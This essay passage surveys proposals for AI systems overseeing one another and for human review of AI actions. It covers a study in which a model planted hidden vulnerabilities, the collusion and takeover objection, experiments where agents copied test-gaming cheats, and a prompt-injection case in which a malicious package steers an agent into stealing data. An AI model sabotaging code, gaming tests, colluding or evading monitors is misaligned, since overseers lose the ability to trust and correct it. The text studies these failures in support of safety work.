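Automatic reviewers in coding products still depend on people. Anthropic and OpenAI write the rules, and the user gets control back after enough refusals. Under a more ambitious proposal, several capable AI systems would watch and limit one another with none in charge, much as rival companies or branches of government do. Its supporters expect people to become too slow to check the most capable systems, but think other AI systems could keep up. Most versions still leave some decisions to people, though they differ on which ones.

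### Three versions of the proposal

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay calls the idea "AI checks and balances". AI systems would criticise each other's plans, audit each other at random and examine each other's internal workings for hidden aims. In the essay's most detailed example, an AI system with aims of its own might find a security hole in some software and keep it secret until it could exploit it. A system whose training rewards only finding and repairing holes does best by disclosing the hole at once. If several such systems compete, and each earns a decent reward only by finding holes that the others overlooked, each has even less to gain from secrecy, because a rival may well disclose the hole first.

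Karnofsky would also mix strong systems with weaker ones that have different limitations. A strong system would then have to deceive all of them as well as the people. Some would be near-copies of that system, and Karnofsky thinks deceiving those may be harder to learn than deceiving a person. People keep an important role in this version, setting the rewards and, when they can follow the argument, settling disputes in which one system accuses another.

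In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people can get trustworthy answers from a group of AI systems without trusting any one of them. Drexler restates the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which divides large projects into four kinds of work. Competing systems propose and criticise plans. People choose a plan, with advice from systems that compete to point out problems. Specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and other systems monitor the work and report to people. Drexler's design is therefore mostly a check that informs a human judge, because the systems restrain one another to make the advice people receive reliable.

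David Brin, a science-fiction writer trained in physics, goes furthest in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (WIRED, 2023). He argues that the only way anyone has ever restrained powerful people is by making them compete and expose each other's misconduct. He therefore wants AI systems to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered identity anchored in a particular piece of hardware, and to earn rewards for denouncing one another. Humans would keep some say over what counts as bad behaviour and could refuse to deal with a system that will not prove its identity, but they would not judge individual cases. Brin expects the arrangement to keep working after human regulators can no longer follow what the systems do.

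Brin (2026) repeats the argument and the comparison of AI systems to competing lawyers, businesses and scientists. The comparison is incomplete, because opposing lawyers argue before a judge, and competing businesses can sue each other in courts that neither controls. In a blog post, Brin (2023) agrees that competitive games need rules and referees. But the WIRED essay deliberately leaves open how the systems would try one another, and Brin admits he does not know whether the idea will work.

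### Evidence, sanctions and motives

An AI system can restrain another only if it can see what the other system does, can penalize that system, and has a reason to do so. The three versions meet these conditions in different ways.

| | Karnofsky | Drexler | Brin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a system can observe | Others' plans, behaviour and perhaps internal workings | Whatever passes through a few deliberately limited channels | Others' operations, and proof of who they are |
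| What it can do about a problem | Report it, or repair a security hole | Criticise a plan or report to people | Denounce the offender and refuse to do business with it |
| Why it would act | Training rewards it for finding faults | Finding faults is its assigned task, in competition with others | It earns memory, computing power or physical resources |
| What people decide | Rewards and disputes | Which plan to adopt | Broad standards, and whom they deal with |

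Brin's identity check establishes which system took an action, but not whether the action was harmful. The other systems would need much more access to find that out. Wider access also gives systems more ways to communicate, and Drexler wants to limit communication to prevent collusion, so a designer has to choose how much evidence to give up to reduce that risk.

A boycott by people and other AI systems hurts only a system that needs business partners, so one with its own money and computers could ignore it. In Drexler's version, and in most of what Karnofsky describes, the only sanction is a report, which someone else has to act on.

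If AI systems are rewarded for reporting one another, someone also has to verify the reports. In Google DeepMind's debate training, the critic learned to quibble and even invent faults when that won rewards. Rival AI systems could likewise learn to make false accusations. If people cannot tell which accusations are true, another AI system has to, and whoever controls that system is the arbiter.

Brin's rewards could also undermine the equality the scheme depends on. Suppose each successful report increases a system's computing power by 5 percent. A system with 15 more successes than its rivals would then have about twice their computing power. The most successful informer would gradually become the hardest for the others to restrain. Rewards that expire, or that systems cannot use to become more capable, would avoid this problem but might motivate the systems less.

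A system could pull ahead for other reasons, such as a better training method. Its rivals would then face the same capability gap that human judges face. Drexler proposes dividing the work among specialised systems instead of building a single system with broad powers. This protects an organisation that follows the design, but Drexler acknowledges that irresponsible or malicious people may build dangerous systems anyway, and concludes that safety also requires strong defences against them.

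### A panel of weaker overseers

These proposals are mostly sketches, but Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, built and measured a small system in which weaker models restrain a stronger one. In Calibrated Collective Oversight, published in May, the strong agent offers several possible actions and gives each a utility, U, for how useful it expects the action to be. One of the options is a cautious baseline, a₀, such as doing nothing. Each overseer, i, then gives every action a score, qᵢ. The penalty for an action, a, is the sum of the differences between its scores and the baseline's:

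Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|.

The system takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where λ determines how much weight the overseers' scores carry. The overseers don't need to agree on what is good, as long as several of them score a dangerous action differently from the baseline. A drawback is that the system also penalizes actions the overseers score as much better than the baseline.

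Suppose an agent offers a thorough software patch with a utility of 1 and a minimal one, the baseline, with a utility of 0.25. Ten overseers each rate the thorough patch 0.6 and the minimal one 0.9. The penalty before weighting by λ is 10 × 0.3 = 3, so the thorough patch scores higher only if λ is below 0.25.

After each action, the system learns whether it was a violation and adjusts λ:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α).

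Here ℓ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the target violation rate people have chosen, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.27 and a safe action lowers it by 0.03. Nine safe actions offset one violation, so the rate settles near one in ten.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough, a medium and a minimal patch for each. For about half the tasks, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security vulnerability in the thorough patch. Ten separate calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as the overseers, and each saw the patch and four random files from the program.

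| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a planted vulnerability | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Overseers, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Overseers, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Overseers, 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventure games that offer chances to lie, steal and betray. Five overseers each watched for one kind of ethical problem. With a 10 percent target, the violation rate was 10.9 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for the unrestrained agent.

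The method thus hits its target quite accurately, but this is little evidence that the overseers can recognise sabotage. A rule that chose the thorough patch at random for 17.6 percent of the tasks and the minimal one for the rest, without using the overseers' scores, would also deploy vulnerabilities in 9.7 percent of cases. It would solve about 15.0 percent of the tasks. The overseers' version solved 15.3 percent, which is one more task out of 300. The scores seem to have added very little in the programming test, but they probably helped more in the games. With a 15 percent target, the agent earned as much reward as the unrestrained one at a violation rate of 12.7 percent. Random mixing at that rate would have earned about a sixth less.

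The method has an advantage over random mixing when conditions change, because nobody needs to know in advance how often the agent will attempt sabotage. In a run with a 5 percent target for violations, Overman and Bayati raised the share of sabotaged tasks from 20 to 80 percent partway through. The violation rate stayed at 6.1 percent after the change, while it rose to 18.2 percent under a majority vote among overseers with an adjustable threshold.

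### Frequent small violations and rare catastrophes

Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the violation rate that holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. After t + 1 actions, the average rate is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1),

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ̄ is the value above which the system always takes the baseline action. With λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 3 and η = 0.3, the agent can commit up to 11 violations beyond the target rate. Over 10,000 actions, 11 extra violations hardly affect the average. This may be acceptable for untidy code or rude messages, which people can correct later, but not if one of the 11 is an attack on a power grid.

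The adjustment rule also works badly for rare events because it reacts only after a violation. During a long safe period, λ keeps falling. In the programming test it could fall to zero, and then the overseers' scores no longer count. If the agent then proposes its first catastrophic action, the system will choose it whenever it has the highest utility, even if all ten overseers object. The recorded violation rate will still be far below the target afterwards. Overman and Bayati therefore recommend separate monitoring of individual actions for extreme risks.

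The method also relies on a hidden arbiter to identify violations. Its proof assumes that the baseline is safe and that something reports each violation correctly. In the programming test, the researchers knew which patches contained a vulnerability because they had requested it. In ordinary use, a person or another AI system would have to identify those patches. If that person or system overlooks half of the violations, the method will keep the reported rate at 10 percent while the true rate is 20 percent. People also choose the target, the baseline and the definition of a violation, so they still set policy even though they don't approve individual actions.

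### Shared blind spots

As in the example of the database deletions, two checkers that each miss 10 percent of harmful actions jointly miss 1 percent only if their misses are independent. If the misses are correlated, the formula is

joint miss rate = p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 percent. Of 1,000 harmful actions, 55 would get past both checkers instead of 10.

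Adding more checkers may not help much if their misses are correlated. A correlation of 0.5 could arise, for example, if about 5.3 percent of harmful actions fool every checker and each checker independently misses 5 percent of the rest. A third checker would then reduce the joint miss rate only from 5.5 to 5.3 percent, and a hundred more would barely reduce it further. If the misses were independent, a third checker would reduce the rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

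A capable opponent could do more damage than expected from these averages by searching for actions that all the checkers miss. Developers should therefore measure what fraction of planted harmful actions get past every checker. Multiplying the individual miss rates underestimates this fraction when the checkers share weaknesses. Overman and Bayati gave their ten copies different files to read, which varied the evidence, but the copies still shared the model's weaknesses.

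### The collusion objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject the whole approach. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare it to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children use a chest of treasure to pay anyone who informs on a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

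They also describe a dilemma. A monitor must be clever enough to understand the tricks of the system it watches, but not so clever that people have to worry about the monitor too. Calibrated Collective Oversight illustrates the first half of this dilemma, since its weak overseers were little help against hidden vulnerabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that the stakes are highest when people use AI systems to work out how to control AI. A system with its own aims would know that it would lose its last chance to pursue them if this work succeeded, so it would search hardest for allies then.

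Drexler replies that designers can make collusion a losing strategy. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly, and harder among many systems with different histories and opposing tasks, especially if a single informer can ruin the plan. Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to prefer the second arrangement, because varied critics find more errors and narrow communication channels prevent unwanted interactions.

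Having more systems helps only if they decide independently. If each of 20 systems is 90 percent likely to join a plot and they decide independently, all 20 will join only about 12 percent of the time. If they all reason alike, all 20 will join 90 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to shared blind spots. Using models from different developers should make their decisions less alike, though developers train on much of the same text. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that models can already exchange secret messages, even when their developers trained them separately.

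Current practice falls well short of Drexler's conditions. OpenAI's code reviewer runs on the same underlying model as the agent whose code it reviews, and Claude models review Claude's actions. Limits on communication can also fail. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages.

Whether rewards for reporting work depends on the systems' goals. Suppose a system values the reward for reporting a plot at 1 and its share of a successful takeover at 1,000. It will then prefer to join the plot unless it thinks the chance of success is below one in a thousand. The 12 percent chance that nobody informs would be more than enough for it to join. But if training has produced a system that cares only about its current task, a share of a future takeover has no value to it, and the small reward is enough to make it report.

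The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI systems would be able to coordinate. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the systems will want a share of the future and can plan together to get it. Drexler accepts that individual systems might deceive people, but expects fixed models, each answering separate questions with limited information, to have little opportunity to organise. The objection that systems would collude is strong against long-running agents with broad knowledge and shared channels, which companies are now deploying, but much weaker against the kind of system Drexler describes. Karnofsky hopes that varied systems will find it difficult to coordinate, but warns that they may eventually do it so well that using one to supervise another is hopeless.

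### Cheating that spreads without a plot

AI systems that check one another can also fail together without agreeing to do so. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents submitted correct code that failed the faulty test or reported the fault, while cheating agents wrote code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

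In team experiments, agents could open a record of code their teammates had submitted. An automatic check labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so a cheat that passed them was also labelled "accepted". In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat and then varied one feature of what agents saw. The table combines several experiments, so small differences between its rows mean little.

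| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| The same, with a warning from an honest agent in the team chat | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The last row is the most relevant to automatic checks. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of them went on to cheat. The rejected code still showed them a method that would pass the test. Some of the 59 might have cheated anyway, since in another experiment 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading only a sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Still, a check that blocks a bad action but leaves it visible to other agents may spread the technique. Vaid proposes testing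 whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop this.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12 percent when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The cheating did not continue on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It did carry over in a separate experiment in which agents moved on to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

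These results count against any balance of power that relies on agents behaving as they do when tested alone. Once the agents were in contact, their failures were no longer independent, even though the models and their instructions had not changed. A developer therefore has to test agents together to know how a group will behave, because an agent that cheats 7 percent of the time by itself looks fairly safe, and a group of them looks safer still if their failures are assumed to be independent.

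But the experiments also support several of the replies to the collusion objection. The reviewer was another copy of GPT-5.6 Luna, and it rejected nearly every cheat that copies of the same model were willing to imitate. Asking a model to find faults evidently changes its behaviour a great deal, as Karnofsky and Drexler expect. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a group containing both models would have had at least one reliable informer. This may not hold elsewhere, as Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

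Limiting communication would have mixed effects, because agents need to see a cheat to copy it but also need to see warnings. In one experiment with unlabelled code and a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. An honest agent's note in the work record explaining why it had stopped had little effect, while warnings in the team chat worked well unless the automatic check had already accepted the cheat. A channel for reporting problems should therefore be separate from the shared work, and reports should arrive before approval. Reversing an approval later helps less. Adding a line saying that an audit had overturned the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

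Vaid did not test rewards for reporting, and the study offers almost no evidence about deliberate collusion. The agents had no common goal that people opposed, did not negotiate or promise each other anything, and had no secret to keep. An agent gained nothing from a teammate's cheating except an example to copy. When the agents explained their reasoning, they often cited the earlier acceptance as permission. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Systems that copy one another's bad habits might be unable to carry out a plot, while systems disciplined enough to ignore a bad example might be better at hiding one.

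## What a human verdict adds when the machine is more accurate

Instead of letting AI systems restrain one another, an organisation can have a machine flag dangerous actions and leave the final say to a person. Whether this stops more harmful actions than the machine would stop alone depends on three rates. Let r be the share of harmful actions that the machine flags, h the probability that the person heeds a correct warning, and u the share of the machine's misses that the person catches. With the person deciding, the catch rate is

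rh + (1 − r)u.

The machine alone catches r, so the human final say is an improvement only if

(1 − r)u > r(1 − h).

The left side is what the person gains by noticing dangers the machine missed, and the right side is what the person loses by dismissing correct warnings.

Anthropic's comparison of its automatic reviewer with 1,053 paid testers gives two of the three rates. The reviewer blocked 937 dangerous commands and allowed 116, so r is 89 percent. The testers refused 6 of those 116, so u is about 5 percent. A person with the final say would add 6 catches, and would catch more than the reviewer alone only if they dismissed fewer than 6 of its 937 correct warnings, which means heeding more than 99.3 percent of them.

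Nobody measured h, because the testers never saw the reviewer's warnings. Its value matters in practice because when Claude is blocked, it sometimes asks the user for approval. Anthropic did not report how often users then approve something dangerous.

The more accurate the machine is, the fewer of its warnings a person can dismiss without doing worse than the machine. The table shows the share of warnings the person must heed to match it.

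| Machine's catch rate | If the person catches 5% of its misses | If the person catches 50% of its misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 89% | 99.4% | 93.8% |
| 99% | 99.95% | 99.5% |

People can do much better than the testers did. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players of a browser game about approving agents' commands missed about a third of the threats over 40,000 plays, though they presumably knew they were looking for threats. Someone who caught two thirds of the reviewer's misses would need to heed only about 92 percent of its warnings.

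That is optimistic, though, because whatever fools the machine may fool the person too. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch "model files" before running the tests, using a second program that steals the user's data. Willison doubts that any version of Anthropic's reviewer could stop this. Most users would probably approve the download too, since fetching files before a test is routine. Willison wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and would rather run agents without access to anything they could damage.

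### False alarms and errors of purpose

The formula measures only catches, but a person with the final say can also release actions that the machine blocked by mistake. In the earlier example of an invented company, the checker flags 29 of 1,010 proposed deletions, 9 of them harmful and 20 harmless. If the engineer releases 18 of the harmless ones and, by mistake, 1 of the harmful ones, the catch rate falls from 90 to 80 percent, but 18 jobs no longer wait overnight. This is worthwhile only if losing a database does less harm than 18 such delays, which is unlikely for a live database.

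The company could also let the engineer block additional actions but not release flagged ones. The engineer could then never lower the catch rate. In the tester study, this arrangement would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent. But false alarms would stand, so it suits actions that nobody can undo. For reversible actions, letting the engineer release them is usually worth the occasional mistake.

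The formula also assumes that someone has already settled which actions are harmful. Sometimes whether an action is harmful depends on facts that only the user has. One command in the browser game read a developer's shell configuration file, which is dangerous if the developer keeps access keys there and mostly harmless otherwise. The agent could not see whether the developer kept keys there.

In other cases the machine misjudges what people want. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to cut storage costs, and the agent proposes deleting seven years of old bookings. The command fits the request and touches nothing in current use, so a reviewer may well approve it. But the company may still want the bookings for reasons that nobody wrote down. Testing whether the reviewer recognises dangerous commands would not reveal this kind of error, and the person who made the request is most likely to notice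 it.

### Why combining judgments needs test data

Complementarity means that people and AI together judge more accurately than either does alone. Early experiments seldom found it. Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to hurt performance in making decisions and improve it in creating content. The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate.

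The average loss did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken separately, so it may not hold for later systems. The dependence on whether the person or the machine is more accurate is more likely to last, because it has the same cause as the high thresholds in the table above. A person who overrules a more accurate adviser will usually be wrong, unless something indicates which cases the adviser gets wrong.

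*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that the parties' confidence alone isn't enough to show which of them to follow in a given case. In its setting, each party gives a calibrated probability that the answer is yes, meaning that the answer is yes in 70 percent of the cases to which the party gives 70 percent. A fixed rule then turns these probabilities into one decision. The rule can be guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate party, whatever the cases are like, only if it follows the same party every time, except where another party is completely certain.

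An invented example shows how a sensible rule can fail. A person and a machine judge the same 100 cases. Each is sure about 50 cases, and is right in 45 of those and in 30 of the other 50. The rule is to accept the verdict of whichever one is sure, and to accept the machine's verdict if both or neither are sure.

| Cases | Person right | Machine right | Rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sure (25) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
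| Only the machine sure (25) | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the person sure (25) | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Neither sure (25) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All (100) | 75 | 75 | 70 |

The person and the machine both report their confidence accurately, yet the rule does worse than either. Each one's high-confidence mistakes all fall in cases that the other would have got right with low confidence. If their errors had overlapped differently, the same rule would have beaten both. An organisation therefore can't know whether a combination will help until it has tested people and the machine on the same cases.

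*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a way to decide which of a machine's answers to release automatically and which to pass to an expert. Experts evaluate some of the answers by the standards they apply to their own work. The organisation uses these evaluations to set a rule that releases as many answers as possible while limiting the error rate among those released. No such rule can assure this limit without a minimum amount of human effort. Even an organisation that wants to automate most decisions will therefore need people who can judge the work, at least while it sets the rule.

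### Sending the doubtful cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the clearest case of people complementing a machine that is better overall. In the study, people and an AI fact-checker judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users were accurate. Specially trained raters had supplied the reference verdicts. The fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as the fact-checker's confidence.

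The AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for a majority vote among people from an online panel with no particular skill at checking facts. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or less, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the people's vote. Passing those sentences to people corrected about 30 more errors than it introduced, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

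Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of help for people judging the doubtful sentences, including search results alone, quotations, the fact-checker's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. Only the search results and selected quotations, shown together without any reasoning or verdict, significantly improved people's accuracy. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

| Who judges | Accuracy |
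|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| The fact-checker alone | 87.7% |
| People take the doubtful sentences, without help | 89.3% |
| The same, with evidence but no verdict | 91.3% |
| Practised people take the doubtful sentences, without help | 90.3% |
| The same, with evidence but no verdict | 90.5% |
| The same, with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

The last three rows come from a later round, after many participants had practised on similar tasks. Unaided individuals' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The evidence no longer helped them, and on the doubtful sentences the full output lowered their accuracy from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. Routing the doubtful sentences to people was still 2.6 points more accurate than using the fact-checker alone.

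Practice may also explain part of the earlier rise from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. The researchers let people from previous rounds take part in that experiment, and they acknowledge that this could have raised the result. They also chose the 62 percent threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to overstate how well a method works. The evidence for routing is good, at least for this task, but the evidence for assistance is weaker and applies mainly to beginners.

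### The same idea on harder tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried the approach on a much wider set of questions, drawn from tests of specialist knowledge, reasoning, reading and fact-finding, and from transcripts in which an AI system might be deceiving someone. On the 952 questions held back for the final measurement, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the majority answer from lay people was right 49.9 percent of the time. The best rule for routing questions by confidence reached 69.3 percent.

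The gain amounts to about 4 questions, far too few to rule out chance. The researchers estimate that a study of this size had only about a 5 percent probability of detecting so small an effect. Routing may have helped slightly or not at all, but a large benefit from these particular rules is unlikely.

In 8.9 percent of cases the model was wrong and the people were right. A rule that sent all of these cases to people and left the rest to the model would have reached about 78 percent accuracy. The actual rule achieved roughly a twentieth of that possible gain. Xu and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that the main obstacle is recognising which cases need a person.

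The two studies differ partly in their tasks. A careful amateur with a search engine can check a sentence about vitamins in strawberries, but few amateurs can answer the graduate-level science questions in the second study. People trailed the machine by 7 points in the fact-checking study and by 19 in the other. More importantly, people were more accurate than the fact-checker where it was unsure, but this was not true in the second study. On the 122 held-back questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, the majority answer from people was right 35.2 percent of the time and the model's answer 37.7 percent. These questions were mostly hard for everyone, so the model's low confidence was not a reason to ask a person.

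Confidence was also a worse guide in the second study, especially on the transcripts about deception. If one picks a right answer and a wrong answer at random from those tasks, the right one has the higher confidence only about half the time. Calibration can't fix this, because a model that is right in 77 percent of cases and reports 77 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence can't help decide which cases to hand over. This is worrying for oversight, since detecting deception is one of the tasks where people would most like a second opinion.

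In some of the deception tasks, people and the model did make different errors. In one set of transcripts, where an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to do something unsafe, people noticed manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model detected technical threats such as suspicious links. An organisation might therefore do better to route cases by the kind of threat than by confidence. This is only a promising idea so far, because the model misjudged just 15 of the 100 transcripts in that set and the researchers found the pattern afterwards.

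Some human advantages may also be temporary. On the fact-finding questions, people were right and the model was wrong in 12 cases, all of which needed only a simple search. The people could use the web, but the model had to answer from memory. Developers could remove much of that advantage by giving the model a search tool.

### Advice that people follow when it is wrong

Showing a person the machine's opinion may lead to a poor verdict, even in a case that a person should decide. For the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, Xu and colleagues showed some participants its two most likely answers with short explanations. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's own 37.7. Participants improved by 17.4 points where the model's preferred answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. They also tended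 to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Most of the gain therefore came from participants adopting correct answers that the model could have given on its own.

Jain and colleagues found similar over-reliance. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, people who saw its reasoning and verdict were right up to 86 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing people only the evidence raised accuracy less, to 79.3 percent, when the verdict was right, but did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

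More effort by the judge does not reliably solve the problem. In one experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct, saw GPT-4's answer and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. All of them knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

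Participants' own research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. After about 16 hours of research each, participants were right 73 to 74 percent of the time, while GPT-4 alone was right 75 percent of the time. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its work, but these gave no overall benefit. For the answers GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of the questions would lead a layperson towards the truth.

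Bonuses did not help much either. Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80 percent accuracy, and those who saw the fact-checker's verdicts still relied on them too much. In a separate experiment, Recchia and colleagues found that a bonus had no significant effect. Carelessness therefore does not fully explain the over-reliance. People who know little about a subject, and who know that their adviser is usually right, have good reason to defer, but their agreement then adds nothing to the adviser's verdict.

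Deference can even look like successful oversight. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered more questions correctly than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, participants who ended up right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who ended up wrong. Participants may have answered when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. That is a sensible way to do well on a quiz, but it would catch few of the model's errors on questions the person knows nothing about.

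An opposing argument may make people rely less on the first answer, as in the debates that improved human judges' accuracy. In the experiment with the other bonus, 192 people each discussed four questions with a chatbot that was right about three of them. Those who only talked to it were right 69 percent of the time, significantly less than the 75 percent they would have scored by always accepting its first answer. Those who first read arguments for both sides were right 73 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from 75 percent. They did better specifically on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Jain and colleagues found that showing people two opposing sets of reasoning reduced over-reliance but did not raise accuracy. People may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as any other kind of help.

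### Giving people evidence without a verdict

These results suggest that where tests have shown the machine to be much more reliable than the available people, its verdict should usually stand, and people can concentrate on reversing its mistakes. Where tests have shown that people do better, they should receive the case and the machine's evidence without its verdict. For a proposed deletion, the evidence might be the user's original request, the database's name, when it was last changed and which programs use it. The engineer would then have to work out whether the deletion made sense.

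If the engineer sees only the commands that the machine flags as dangerous, they can infer its verdict even when it is hidden. Mixing in some commands that the machine would have allowed would prevent this, and would also show how often the engineer catches what the machine misses. The sample has to be small because reviewing these extra commands takes more of the engineer's time.

In the fact-checking study, a program checked that the quotations matched the web pages word for word. Evidence about an agent's command may be less reliable than that. Nobody has published a test of whether evidence without a verdict helps people judge coding agents' commands, and the results for practised fact-checkers are a reason not to assume it would.

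Another easy precaution is to ask people for their own judgment before they see the machine's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced over-reliance, but Recchia and colleagues' participants recorded a first estimate and still moved towards the wrong answer. A first judgment is worth protecting only if the person has some basis for it. Organisations should therefore choose reviewers who know something the machine doesn't, such as which customers depend on an old database, and repeat the tests as the reviewers and the machine improve.

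### Questions about what people want

The answers to some questions depend entirely on what people want. Jain and colleagues describe human preferences as an area in which people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. This slightly overstates the case, since people often misreport their preferences, contradict themselves or answer in a hurry. A model might predict what a user would want after an hour's thought better than the user can say in ten seconds. But nobody can confirm that prediction without asking people at some point, and an old confirmation may no longer hold because people change their minds.

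Whether to delete the seven years of old bookings is partly a question of this kind. A machine can establish which programs read the records, what storage costs and what the law requires. If the law allows either choice, the company still has to decide how much it cares about its own history, however accurate the machine is. The person who decides this sets the standard for judging the agent's work, so it makes little sense to compare that person's accuracy with the machine's.

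Such decisions come up more often with plans than with single commands, and many of the plans that Claude Code users reject are probably safe but unwanted. A study that scored users only on recognising danger would count each of those rejections as a false alarm.

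## How far human judgment can stretch as AI grows more capable

A person judging an AI system's work may lack the time and attention to check it, or the understanding to tell good work from bad. An engineer with 1,010 proposed deletions to review may know exactly which databases matter and still approve a dangerous deletion late in the day. The same engineer could study one page of a new proof for a week without learning whether it is right. These limits are separate, so a second engineer would help with the deletions but not with the proof. More capable AI makes both limits worse, because it works faster and does things that fewer people can follow.

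### How little a judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate between two AI systems a judge must read to settle it. The paper describes the disputed computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits (zeros or ones) into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Alice claims that the circuit's final output is 0 and writes down the output of every gate. Bob claims that the final output is 1 and names one gate whose recorded output he says does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs. If Alice wrote 0 for an AND gate whose inputs are both 1, Bob wins. Bob also wins if he shows that Alice recorded a final output of 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

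If Alice's final answer is false, her record must contain a bad gate, because a record in which every gate follows from its inputs ends in the right answer. Naming one of s gates takes log₂ s bits, so the judge inspects at most

log₂ s + 3

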